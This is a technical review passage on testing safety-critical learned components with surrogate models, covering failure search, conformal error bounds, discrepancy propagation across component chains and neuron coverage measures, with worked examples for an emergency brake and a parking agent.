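Training an agent by trial and error, for example to park a car, produces a record of thousands of attempts. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, reuse that record as training data. Their tool, Indago, trains a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the agent will fail. A search algorithm then alters starting situations to raise the predicted chance of failure, and the agent runs only in those where that chance is highest. They report finding 50% more failures than earlier techniques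 did.

Much of the record comes from an agent that was only partly trained. That agent may crash into a wall that the finished agent always avoids, so a classifier trained on early attempts learns to predict the failures of the partly trained agent rather than those of the finished one. *Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that extends Indago, discards the first half of the record, as the original tool does.

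The thesis replaces Indago's classifier with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. The test case is a simulated car that has to park in one of 20 lanes, some of them occupied. About 2% of the 8,790 recorded attempts are failures, so a classifier that always predicted success would be about 98% accurate but useless for the search. Across 50 experiments, the search found 27.8% more failures with the Bayesian network than with the original classifier, even though the network did not score significantly better on two standard metrics for rare classes. Scores on recorded attempts may be a poor measure of how well a surrogate guides a search, because the search moves to situations the record barely covers. This evidence comes from one small study of one parking task.

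A search that only maximises the predicted chance of failure can return many versions of the same crash. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) therefore has Indago also search for test situations that differ from one another. *DreamTest* (2026) replaces the classifier with a world model, which can predict how a situation develops as well as how it ends.

DeepJanus, a tool by Riccio and Tonella (2020), searches for pairs of very similar inputs instead of single failures. The component handles one input in each pair correctly and fails on the other, so the failure boundary runs between them. The search tries to make the inputs in each pair as alike as possible and the pairs as different from each other as possible. DeepJanus runs the original component throughout, but its pairs would make a demanding test for a surrogate. A surrogate that predicts a pass for both inputs has made a false-safe error,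 and one that predicts a failure for both has raised a false alarm. If two braking runs have true margins of 0.1 m and −0.1 m, overestimating both by 0.2 m is enough to cause a false-safe error, and underestimating both by the same amount causes a false alarm.

### What the search can miss

A search that follows a boundary may never find a second failure region elsewhere. Moss and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with two separate regions, one less likely to occur than the other, and allowed 90 runs:

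| Rules used | Share of runs that failed | Error in the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain input only | 4% | 4% |
| Predicted boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failure region only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Testing only at the predicted boundary found many failures but gave a nearly useless estimate. Exploration alone gave an estimate about as good as the one from all three rules together, but it found few failures for the developers to study.

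The U rule explores somewhat, because predictions for inputs far from all earlier runs have a large standard deviation. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* notes that the rule remains effective even before the first failure has been found. But this depends on the assumed average. Suppose the first 20 braking runs all stop with about 2.5 m to spare, and the software takes 2.5 m as the average, with a spread of 1 m. For an input unlike any of the 20, the model predicts 2.5 m plus or minus 1 m. U is then 2.5, which is above the stopping threshold, so the search can end without any runs in that part of the range. Assuming an average of zero avoids this but requires more runs.

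More inputs make the problem much worse, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. The runway detector search had only two inputs, and Moss and colleagues suggest adding others, such as the time of day and the weather. Failures also do not always lie next to one another. Montero González points out that a parking situation halfway between two failures need not be a failure, and decided against creating artificial failures by interpolating between real ones. A model that has missed some of the ways to fail can also give a failure rate that is too low, which the subtitle of *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026) describes as "unconservative estimates left by unlearned failure modes".

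The model's uncertainty can also be too small. The formula for the standard deviation does not include the recorded margin y, so once s and ℓ are fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the engineer has tested. Suppose the brake stops with 2.0 m to spare when the sun is at 10 degrees and with 1.9 m to spare at 20 degrees, but glare blinds the camera between 14 and 16 degrees. A model with a large ℓ might predict 1.95 m plus or minus 0.2 m at 15 degrees. U would be almost 10, so the search would never test there. Refitting s and ℓ after each run helps only if some run falls within the glare range.

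Even without glare, the brake's margin jumps whenever full braking starts one frame later. A model that fits a smooth curve through these jumps will be too confident near the boundary, where the verdicts depend on the jumps.

Another approach corrects the model's uncertainty estimates using its actual errors. *AK-MCS-C2* (Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, 2026) adds conformal prediction to AK-MCS. In its basic form, conformal prediction compares predictions with results the model has not seen and widens the intervals until they contain a chosen share of those results. It does not require normally distributed errors, but its usual guarantee requires that the results used for the correction and the later ones come from the same source in no particular order. A search that seeks difficult inputs may not meet that condition.

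For the same reason, the inputs from a search cannot also serve as an unbiased test set. The runway detector failed on 57% of the inputs chosen by the search, about a hundred times its estimated failure rate in use. The surrogate's discrepancy on these inputs is also unrepresentative. It tends to look too large when measured before each refit, because the search tends to select inputs where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain, and it looks too small when measured afterwards, because the surrogate has been fitted to those results.

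If the search picks its inputs by a random draw with known probabilities, the engineer can correct for the selection. Each result receives the weight

w = probability of the input in use / probability of the input in the search

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failures divided by the sum of all weights. An input that the search picks 50 times as often as it occurs on the road then counts for one fiftieth. The U rule always takes the candidate with the smallest U, so it leaves no such probabilities behind. An engineer who uses it needs a separate random set of runs, held out from the start.

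The surrogate left after a search is also more accurate in some regions than in others. Bloem and colleagues compared two searches on the Infineon voltage reference, whose output depends on two supply voltages and the temperature. Both searches began with 25 random simulations and were limited to 100. One kept testing where the surrogate was most uncertain and reached a typical error of 0.02 millivolts across the whole range. The other looked for the highest and lowest output voltages. It found them more consistently, but its typical error stayed at 0.04 to 0.06 millivolts, and Bloem and colleagues expect such a surrogate to be accurate only near those extremes. Neither error matters for this circuit, because its output stayed more than 25 millivolts inside its limits.

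Searching one input at a time was also slower in the experiment. A simulation took about one minute when the engineers submitted many at once, but two minutes when each had to wait for the previous result. With 40 simulators available, a one-at-a-time search leaves 39 idle. An engineer can instead choose several inputs per round by temporarily treating the model's prediction for the first input as a real result when picking the next, although these choices rest on less information.

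### Replaying failures on the original

In the loop described above, the original produces every failure, so none needs confirming, at least within the simulator. A failure seen only on a surrogate still has to be confirmed. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, for example, finds collisions by running the emergency brake on generated images. It recalculates each collision with higher numerical precision before marking a cell as unsafe, which guards against rounding errors but not against errors in the images. To find out whether the collision also happens with the simulator's own images, an engineer has to render the run.

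Such a replay is possible only if the simulator can recreate the surrogate's inputs. This is easy when the surrogate's only latent is the height of the sun. When the surrogate has four latents without physical meaning, nobody knows which scene corresponds to their values. The engineer can only repeat the run from the same distance and speed in many different scenes and check whether any ends in a collision. If none does, the failure may be a false alarm, or the scenes tried may not include the one that causes it.

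A failure that recurs still needs an explanation. In the brightness and contrast experiment by He and colleagues, one failed run ended at the beginning of the runway because the simulated aircraft had run out of fuel, a cause unrelated to the camera or the network.

The simulator only approximates the road, so a failure confirmed in simulation may not occur in reality. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg and colleagues ran the same test scenarios for a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators. The results differed noticeably, and the system violated its safety requirement in different scenarios. In *Mind the Gap!* (2022), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small physical self-driving car with its simulated counterpart. Many test results carried over from one to the other, but some important ones did not. How often simulated failures recur in reality will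 depend on the simulator and the component, so an engineer cannot assume that a rate measured on another project applies.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* states that failures found in world models have been shown to transfer to real systems, citing *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026). Ward and colleagues train a world model on normal runs of a two-armed robot and raise an alarm when the model's uncertainty becomes unusually high. This can detect a failure while the robot is working, but it is not evidence that a failure first seen in a world model will later occur on the robot.

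Safety also limits physical replays. Moss and colleagues propose flying a representative selection of the tested approaches and comparing the detector's outputs with those from the simulator. They would fly only the approaches that are safe, so the most dangerous predicted failures will remain untested in the air.

### Replaying predicted passes

Search methods usually run the original component only on the inputs that the surrogate predicts are most likely to fail. These runs reveal false alarms but not false-safe errors, which occur on inputs that the surrogate predicts will pass.

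Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, show how many failures can hide there. They examined published world models that predict whether a robot's planned movements will complete a task. To obtain failures, they altered successful movements, for instance by making the gripper let go too early, and carried out the altered versions to see what really happened. In one group of simulated tasks, this gave 484 failures and 1,196 successes. Their error rates for one published model, with 0.5 as the dividing line between predicted failure and success, correspond to about these numbers:

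| | Really failed | Really succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted failure** | 101 | 365 |
| **Predicted success** | 383 | 831 |

Replaying all 466 predicted failures would confirm 101 of them, expose 365 false alarms, and miss the other 383 failures. Replaying predicted successes at random would find failures more often, because 32% of them actually failed, compared with 22% of the predicted failures. The mix of cases is artificial, because Xu and colleagues altered the movements on purpose, but the model clearly could not distinguish successes from failures.

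They found the same tendency on a physical robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. In two evaluations of 15 failed movements each, models not trained on altered movements predicted images closer to the successful outcome than to the failed one in 12 to 15 of the 15 cases.

Suppose a surrogate of the brake screens 100,000 runs and predicts 2,000 collisions. Besides those 2,000, an engineer could replay some of the predicted passes with the smallest margins, where an ordinary discrepancy is most likely to reverse the verdict. These replays will probably reveal the most false-safe errors, but not those caused by something the surrogate leaves out, such as glare in a run that it predicts will end with 5 m to spare. Finding those errors requires replaying a random sample of all predicted passes. If 300 random replays produce no collision, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than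 1% of the predicted passes are wrong, but almost 1,000 of the 98,000 could still be collisions.

The replays can also improve the surrogate. Xu and colleagues retrained the published models on altered movements and their real outcomes, including alterations that did no harm. In the group of tasks shown above, the share of failures that the model predicted as successes fell from 79% to 30%, although the average over four retrained models was 38%. False alarms rose from about 31% to 38% of real successes. On the robot arm, the number of failures predicted to look like successes fell to 4–6 out of 15.

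With equal numbers of failures and equal training, using altered movements as the failures widened the gap between the model's scores for successes and failures to 0.124, compared with only 0.014 for failures collected from the robot's ordinary attempts. An altered movement starts out exactly like a successful one, so it shows the model which change turns success into failure, as a DeepJanus pair does.

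A surrogate that makes few false-safe errors may still need repair. In another group of simulated tasks, the published model mistook only 2.5% of failures for successes, but it also predicted failure for 99.7% of the movements that succeeded, so replaying its predicted failures would mean replaying almost every movement.

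## Measuring surrogate error and turning it into a safety claim

A surrogate can look good on one measure and bad on another because the measures cover different kinds of error. The robot model, for example, made few false-safe errors but raised constant false alarms.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Average output error | How far is the surrogate's output from the component's on a typical input? |
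| Image similarity | How closely do generated images resemble the camera's? |
| Verdict agreement | How often do the surrogate and the original both meet the requirement or both violate it? |
| False-safe rate near the failure boundary | Of the close cases that the original fails, how many does the surrogate pass? |

Average output error is the easiest to measure because it needs only single frames, but it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose one surrogate always reports distances 0.3 m shorter than the component does, while another matches the component exactly on 97% of frames and reports distances 10 m too short on the other 3%. Both have an average error of 0.3 m. The constant error moves the stopping point by about 0.3 m, while the occasional 10 m error can cause a test to miss a serious collision.

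Image similarity applies only to surrogates that generate images, and it is a poor guide to how the system will behave. For the car on the hill, a surrogate that generated slightly less accurate images produced a far more accurate path.

Verdict agreement and the false-safe rate are closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but they require whole runs of the original. Suppose an engineer runs the emergency brake and its surrogate on the same 10,000 cases, and calls a case close if the original's safety margin is within 0.5 m of zero:

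| | Cases | Wrong verdicts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the failure boundary | 9,600 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Close to it | 400 | 100 | 75% |
| All | 10,000 | 110 | 98.9% |

The overall figure of 98.9% mostly reflects easy cases, such as a slow car in light rain. The surrogate is wrong in one in four cases where the verdict is in doubt.

Even the 75% agreement figure doesn't separate false-safe errors from false alarms. Suppose the original violates the requirement in 150 of the 400 close cases. If 80 of the surrogate's 100 wrong verdicts are false-safe errors and 20 are false alarms, it passes 53% of the real failures. If those numbers are reversed, it passes only 13%, though agreement is still 75%. An engineer who will see only the surrogate's verdicts may prefer to divide the false-safe errors by the number of passes. In the first scenario, the surrogate passes 310 close cases, of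 which 80, or 26%, are really failures.

Widening the band from 0.5 m to 3 m would add many easy cases and raise the agreement, so the engineer should choose the width before looking at the results. The engineer should also examine the ten wrong verdicts outside the band separately. In each, the discrepancy in the margin exceeds 0.5 m, which suggests that the surrogate leaves out a cause, such as glare.

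### A bound on the discrepancy in the margin

These measures describe cases where the engineer has already run the original. To rely on the surrogate alone in a new case, the engineer needs a bound on its error there.

In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) define such a limit for surrogates that predict the safety margin of a whole run. They calculate the margin from a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. For "the distance always stays above zero", the margin is the smallest distance during the run. For two requirements joined by "and", it is the smaller of their margins, so a single number can cover both collisions and needless braking.

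A surrogate that is never off by more than δ would be ideal, but that is hard to establish. Fan and colleagues therefore allow exceptions. A (δ, ε)-surrogate satisfies

Pr( |original margin − surrogate margin| ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

for inputs drawn at random from a distribution that the engineer supplies. With δ = 0.3 m and ε = 0.05, the two margins differ by at most 0.3 m in at least 95% of cases.

Whenever the two margins are within δ of each other,

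original margin ≥ surrogate margin − δ

so a surrogate margin above δ means that the original's margin is positive and the brake meets the requirement. If the surrogate predicts a gap of 0.5 m and δ is 0.3 m, the real gap is at least 0.2 m. By the same reasoning, a surrogate margin below −δ means a violation. Anything between −δ and δ is undecided, and the engineer has to run the original.

The undecided band is 2δ wide, so a less accurate surrogate leaves more cases to run on the original. If the surrogate's margins are spread evenly from −1 m to 4 m, a δ of 0.3 m leaves 12% of cases undecided, which limits the speed-up to about 8 times. A δ of 1 m leaves 40% undecided and limits the speed-up to about 2.5 times.

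False-safe errors occur only when the surrogate overestimates the margin. An engineer who cares only about these errors can bound overestimates alone, and that bound is often smaller than one that covers errors in both directions.

### Split conformal prediction

Fan and colleagues find δ with split conformal prediction, which works for any type of surrogate and any distribution of errors. With 198 runs of the original and ε = 0.05, the procedure is as follows:

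1. Draw 198 inputs at random, in the proportions in which they occur in use, run the original on each and record the margins.
2. Fit the surrogate to a random half of the results.
3. For each of the other 99 runs, calculate the absolute difference between the original's margin and the surrogate's. These are the calibration errors.
4. Sort the n calibration errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank ceil((n + 1)(1 − ε)), where "ceil" means rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so δ is the 95th smallest error.

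This works because, if a new run comes from the same source as the 99 calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked together. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than δ.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The assumption fails if the calibration runs take place in light rain and the new run in heavy rain, if a boundary search picked the calibration runs, or if someone retrains the component between calibration and the new run.

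A bad surrogate doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because its large errors lead to a large δ. But a finite δ requires at least 19 calibration runs for a 95% bound, 99 for a 99% bound, and 999 for a 99.9% bound. With fewer, the rank for the bound is larger than n and the only valid δ is infinite, although Fan and colleagues conclude that the method can potentially give the required level of guarantee with any number of samples. To limit exceptions to one in a million, an engineer would need 999,999 runs of the original, and the surrogate was meant to avoid running the original that often.

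The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With one set of 99 errors, the true share of new runs within δ has a 44% chance of being below 95% and a 2.5% chance of being below 90%. A safety claim based on a single calibration set should allow for this, for example by using more runs or a higher rank.

### Where the other 5% can lie

In the 10,000-case example, a 95% bound allows the discrepancy to exceed δ in up to 500 cases. Only 400 cases lie close to the failure boundary, so the discrepancy could exceed δ in all of them and the surrogate would still satisfy the definition, provided the other 96% of cases were within the bound. The original violates the requirement in 150 of the close cases. The surrogate's margin could be above δ in all 150, and the engineer would then pass them all.

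This can easily happen in practice. A run often ends close to the boundary because something delayed the braking, and the surrogate may leave out the cause of that delay. A low failure rate makes the problem worse. If the brake fails in 2% of all cases, a surrogate could miss every failure and still be within an allowance of 5%.

Fan and colleagues warn that their guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all inputs, not for each input. An engineer can get a more specific guarantee by calibrating on a narrower group, such as runs where the surrogate's margin is between −1 m and 1 m. The 95% then applies only to that group. But the engineer has to be able to identify the group without running the original. A run in glare for which the surrogate predicts a gap of 5 m would be left out, even if the car really collides.

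Fan and colleagues divide the input range into regions and calibrate in each with new runs. A region counts as safe if the surrogate's lowest margin there is above δ, and as unsafe if its highest margin is below −δ. Otherwise they split the region and try again. In a lane-keeping example, the method classified 77.2% of the range as safe and 22.0% as unsafe, and left 0.8% undecided. For an F-16 fighter jet pulling up, 43.5% was safe, 56.1% unsafe and 0.4% undecided.

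The undecided shares are small partly because a region too small to split further is labeled unsafe if even one simulation in it fails, even when most are safe. The splitting also takes many simulations. In a version of the hill problem with two inputs, the final division had 364 regions with 100 simulations each, or 36,400 in all.

Fan and colleagues' results for a simulator of blood sugar in people with diabetes have a weaker basis, because they used only 10 simulations per region. Even if all 10 served as calibration errors, a 95% bound would require the 11th smallest error, which doesn't exist. The 95% confidence reported for those regions therefore doesn't follow from the procedure they describe.

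### Bounds that depend on the state

A component's errors often depend on where the system is in its state space, so a single bound wide enough for the worst regions is needlessly wide elsewhere. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) calculates a separate bound for each region. A verification tool then uses these bounds as the allowed error around the true position to calculate all the states the system could reach.

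For each run and each region, they record only the largest error the network made while the system was in that region. This gives one number per run, so the calculation remains valid even if errors in neighbouring frames are related or have a lasting cause such as blur. They then apply the rank rule to these numbers.

For a 95% guarantee over the whole run, the regions' allowances can total at most 5%. A finer division therefore means a stricter requirement for each region, as with the bins for detection probabilities, and a region with too few runs gets an infinite bound. A search algorithm chooses the borders, giving extra weight to regions the system visits often and to the early part of each run, because early errors have more time to grow. Geng and colleagues use one set of runs to choose the borders and another to calculate the bounds, so the choice cannot make the bounds look better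 than they are.

They compared their method with one that sets a separate bound for each time step. The table shows the version of each method whose reachable set, the states that the tool could not rule out, had the smallest total size. A smaller set makes it easier to prove the system safe. The target was for 95% of runs to stay within the bounds throughout.

| Example | Bounds set by | Reachable set | Test runs within bounds | Computing time |
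|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | State, 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Car on a hill | Time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | State, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | Time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

The car on the hill estimates its position from deliberately blurred images, and the blur makes the errors vary sharply with position. Using seven regions shrank the reachable set by 21% but took more than five times as long, because the tool has to follow a separate branch whenever the set crosses a border between regions. With only two regions, the set's size was over 9, much larger than with any of the time-based bounds.

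The one-tenth-scale racing car uses laser distance measurements to steer around a corner. Its reachable set shrank by only 0.5%, and the guaranteed distance from the wall grew by about 1 cm, to 20.95 cm. Most of its errors occur near the corner. Each run probably reaches the corner at about the same time, so bounds set by time can capture much of this pattern.

State-dependent bounds only partly solve the problem of the 4%. An engineer could give the states just before a collision their own region and bound. But the guaranteed percentage is calculated over all runs, including those that never enter the region. If 0.5% of runs enter it and the guarantee allows the bound to fail in 1% of runs, the bound could fail in every run that enters the region and the guarantee would still hold. To rule that out, the engineer has to calibrate on runs that enter the region and claim the percentage for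 those runs only. Regions based on position and speed also cannot separate a run in glare from one under an overcast sky.

### Errors passed along a chain of components

Sometimes nobody can run the complete original system, because different suppliers build and test its parts. Suppose a brake's distance network, controller and braking hardware have each been tested separately, and each has a surrogate. The engineer then has to work out how the surrogates' errors combine.

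If the engineer knows how strongly each component amplifies a change in its input, simple arithmetic gives a bound on the combined error. Suppose the first surrogate is off by at most 0.1, and the second component at most doubles any difference in its input. If the second surrogate adds an error of up to 0.2, the total error is at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. For a neural network, the amplification factor is often unknown or far too large to be useful.

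Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, a paper from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, do without these factors. They compare whole collections of values instead of single outputs. Their main measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of values:

distance² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 · mean k(a, b)

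Here a and a′ come from one set, b and b′ come from the other, and k measures the similarity of two values and is highest when they are identical. If both sets come from the same distribution, values from different sets are on average as similar as values from the same set, so the distance is close to zero.

The method works through the chain in order:

1. Measure the distance between the simulated inputs and a sample of real ones.
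2. For the first component, take the recorded pairs of inputs and outputs from its own tests and give each pair a weight. The weighted inputs must be no farther from the simulated inputs than the distance found in step 1. Among all permitted weights, choose the ones that put the weighted outputs farthest from the surrogate's outputs.
3. Use that largest distance as the limit for the next component, and repeat to the end of the chain.
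4. Among all final outputs within the last limit, find the distribution with the most failures. Its failure rate is the upper bound for the real system.

In effect, the method finds the worst mix of conditions still compatible with the data. If heavy rain makes up 10% of the simulated inputs and the distance allows up to 15%, the weights can shift towards the heavy-rain images that the network handled worst.

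Reeb and colleagues tested the method on eight standard problems, none with a neural network as the real system. They set each failure limit so that the true failure rate was 1%, and called a bound invalid if it was below 1%. They compared the method with two simpler ones. One counts failures in the simulation and adds a statistical allowance. The other fits a second set of surrogates to the component tests and moves the failure limit by the 95th percentile of the difference between the two simulations. This is much like the δ rule, but with another surrogate in place of the original.

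| Surrogates | Simulated inputs | Invalid: propagation | Invalid: counting failures | Invalid: second surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Match real use | 5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Inexact | Match real use | 0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Exact | Biased | 0% | 67.5% | 70% |
| Inexact | Biased | 0% | 67.5% | 75% |

When the simulated inputs differed from real use, both simpler methods usually gave a failure rate below the true one, even with exact surrogates. Moving the limit by a fixed margin didn't help, because the margin came from the same biased inputs. A second surrogate can share the first one's mistaken assumptions, in which case their outputs match each other but not the real system's.

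The propagated bounds were nearly always valid but often very loose. With inexact surrogates and biased inputs, the average bound for a true failure rate of 1% ranged from about 14% to 93%, depending on the problem. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds are higher than safety applications usually allow, and suggest using the method as a check before expensive real-world tests.

Their proof also assumes that the component tests cover the inputs that occur in the complete system. If a controller is tested only with accurate distances, its response to an estimate that is 11 m too long is never recorded, so no choice of weights can include that response in the calculation. The circuit engineers had the same problem with damaged chips.

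Reeb and colleagues developed the method for chains without feedback and left feedback loops to future work. An engineer could write out the brake's 140 frames as one long chain, but the bounds are already loose after a few components and would probably be useless after several hundred.

### Taking the surrogate to a new environment

A surrogate that was accurate in the environment its data came from may be wrong in another, such as a country with different roads. Peper and colleagues check the old error intervals against data from the new environment and combine the result with verification. A model checker uses the intervals to calculate a minimum probability that a run is safe, and the comparison with new data gives the confidence that the intervals still apply. The safety claim includes both figures, for example "with 90% confidence, at least 99% of runs are safe".

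Suppose the old interval for missing an obstacle at a certain distance is 2% to 10%. The method starts with a uniform prior over miss rates. If the component misses 5 of 100 obstacles in the new environment, the confidence that the true rate is within the interval is 93%. With 20 misses, it drops to about 0.1%. With no misses, it is 13%, because the true rate is probably below 2%. Low confidence therefore shows that the environment has changed, but not that it has become more dangerous.

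In Peper and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated agent has to reach a target whose position it can only estimate. The confidence was between 65% and 78% in four sets of runs from the original environment, and zero in ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates. The confidence separated the two groups perfectly, but so did the agent's success rate, which was 100% in the original environment and at most 50.5% in the shifted ones. They left out smaller shifts, where an engineer would most need the check, because they could not clearly label those environments as inside or outside the model.

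How they combine the results is another weakness. The method produces a confidence for each small region of the state space, and their theorem covers the most cautious way of combining these confidences. In the experiments they use the median instead, because regions with little data would otherwise lower the result. But up to half of the regions can have a confidence below the median, and these could include all the regions close to the failure boundary.

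Raising one level of the claim can also lower the other. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new error probabilities, but they widen the range from which the model checker takes the worst case, which lowers the guaranteed safety. Region size also affects both levels. In a small comparison that used the same agent throughout, shrinking the regions from 1 by 1 to 0.5 by 0.5 units raised the guaranteed probability of success from 3.6% to 99.98%, while the confidence in the new data fell from 46% to 41%.

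Peper and colleagues also applied the method to the car on the hill. They report two starting states, both with a guaranteed success probability of 99.91%. In both, the car is already close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed. They name scalability as the method's main limitation.

### How the closed loop leaves the calibration data behind

A system can also move away from its calibration data without any change in the environment, because the component's errors affect which states come next.

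Suppose an engineer collects calibration images with a controller that receives the true distance. At 96.84 km/h, the controller starts full braking 48 m from the obstacle, and the car has slowed to about 60 km/h when it is 20 m away. When the real network supplies the distance instead, it overestimates it and delays the braking by 7 m. The car is then still travelling at about 71 km/h at 20 m, a combination of speed and distance that the calibration data don't contain. If the extra speed blurs the image, the next estimate may be worse than any in the data, which moves the car even farther from the conditions the data cover.

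A bound for single frames is therefore a weak basis for a claim about whole runs. Even if the frames were independent and the calibration data were right, a 95% bound per frame would hold for all 140 frames in fewer than one run in a thousand. To reach 95% for the whole run by adding up the frames' failure probabilities, the engineer would have to limit each one to 0.036%, which would take at least 2,799 calibration runs.

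Calibrating on whole runs avoids both problems. The engineer starts each run from a randomly chosen situation, lets the actual network and controller drive, and records one number at the end, such as the error in the predicted margin or the largest error in the distance. The data then include the states that the network's mistakes lead to. Fan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues both calibrate this way. The guarantee holds only while the network, the controller and the mix of starting situations stay the same, so the engineer has to recalibrate after any of them changes.

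This is especially difficult when the bound itself affects how the system acts. Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction to restrict the actions of a simulated robot that stands in for a taxiing aircraft. The set of possible positions derived from a neural network should contain the true one with a chosen probability, say 95%, and the robot may take only actions that are safe enough from every position in the set. A higher probability leads to larger sets, so the robot more often has no permitted action. At 99% and above, the robot was less likely to leave the taxiway, but mainly because it was very likely to get stuck first.

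The calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway. The restricted robot visits some positions more often than others, so the 95% may not hold for the images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot yet prove the safety guarantee they want. They suggest running the restricted robot to collect new images, recalibrating on those, and repeating. Each recalibration changes the permitted actions and thus the positions the robot visits, and they have not yet investigated whether the process leads to a valid guarantee.

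## Test coverage measures and what they show

Error rates and conformal bounds describe the kinds of runs an engineer has made. If none of those runs took place at night, neither number measures how far the surrogate and the original differ at night. Coverage measures can expose such gaps by giving the share of a defined set, such as neuron states or combinations of weather conditions, that the tests reach.

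The tests that matter for a surrogate are those an engineer runs on both it and the original. They should cover the places where the two could differ: conditions missing from the surrogate's data, causes the surrogate leaves out, and the area around the failure boundary. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York, calls for test data that are sufficient in coverage and separate from the learning data, but this requirement doesn't specify what to count when measuring coverage.

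### Structural coverage in conventional software

In ordinary programs, engineers count parts of the code. The simplest measure is the share of lines that the tests execute. A stricter one is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a hand-written rule brakes if the obstacle is close and the car is moving. Three tests are enough:

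| Obstacle close | Car moving | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

The second test differs from the first only in the distance, and the third differs from the first only in the movement. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the second test would reveal the mistake, because the car would brake for a distant obstacle. The first test alone would not reveal it, even though it executes the whole rule.

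Life-critical aviation software has to meet this criterion, but in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues point out that it doesn't fit neural networks. A network's code does the same multiplications and additions for every image, with no separate line for a case such as a close obstacle. What the network has learned is in its weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran a single random input through each of their networks, and it usually executed 100% of the code while activating less than 10% of the neurons.

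Some researchers have adapted MC/DC by treating neurons as conditions. One version, sign-sign coverage, measures whether a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer (*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, 2020). In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) provide a tool that calculates MC/DC coverage and several simpler measures, which they tried on networks including TaxiNet.

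### Counting neurons

The simplest of these measures is neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test:

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

T is the test set, N is the set of neurons, and the vertical bars stand for the number of elements. (The formula printed in the paper requires every test to activate the neuron, but the definition in the text requires only one.)

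Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang et al., 2020) gives an example with six neurons and one input. Four neurons are active at a threshold of 0, which gives 67% coverage, but only one is active at 0.75, which gives 17%. A low threshold can also make the measure useless, because ordinary inputs soon activate every neuron and further tests cannot raise the score.

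Pei and colleagues used neuron coverage as one of two goals in a search for errors. The search starts from an input on which several networks trained for the same task agree. It then changes the input step by step to make one network less confident in the shared answer while the others stay confident, and to activate an inactive neuron. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

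The first goal is directly useful for checking a surrogate. If the surrogate is a network that accepts the same images as the original, an engineer can use this method to search for images on which the two disagree. This search doesn't need neuron coverage.

*DeepGauge* (2018) takes the training data into account. It records the lowest and highest output of each neuron over all training inputs. Neuron boundary coverage then counts how many of these limits the tests exceed:

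NBC(T) = (neurons above their highest value + neurons below their lowest value) / (2 · |N|)

If a network has 100 neurons and the tests push 30 of them above their highest training value and 10 below their lowest, the coverage is 40/200, or 20%. A related measure, k-multisection coverage, divides each neuron's training range into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.

Boundary coverage measures the extent to which tests push individual neurons outside the range of values they took on the training data. The specification's operating boundary may lie elsewhere, and a neuron outside its usual range doesn't necessarily bring the braking system closer to a collision. A score of 100% is not a sensible target, since realistic inputs may never push some neurons past their limits.

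### Measuring surprise

Counting neurons gives little information about a single test, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measure how unusual a network's response to an input is compared with its responses to the training data. They record the outputs of a chosen set of neurons as a list of numbers, called the activation trace, and offer two ways to compare traces.

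The first estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one:

LSA(x) = −log(density of training traces at x)

A trace in a sparsely populated area has a low density and therefore a high surprise. The second is for classifiers and uses distances:

DSA(x) = a / b

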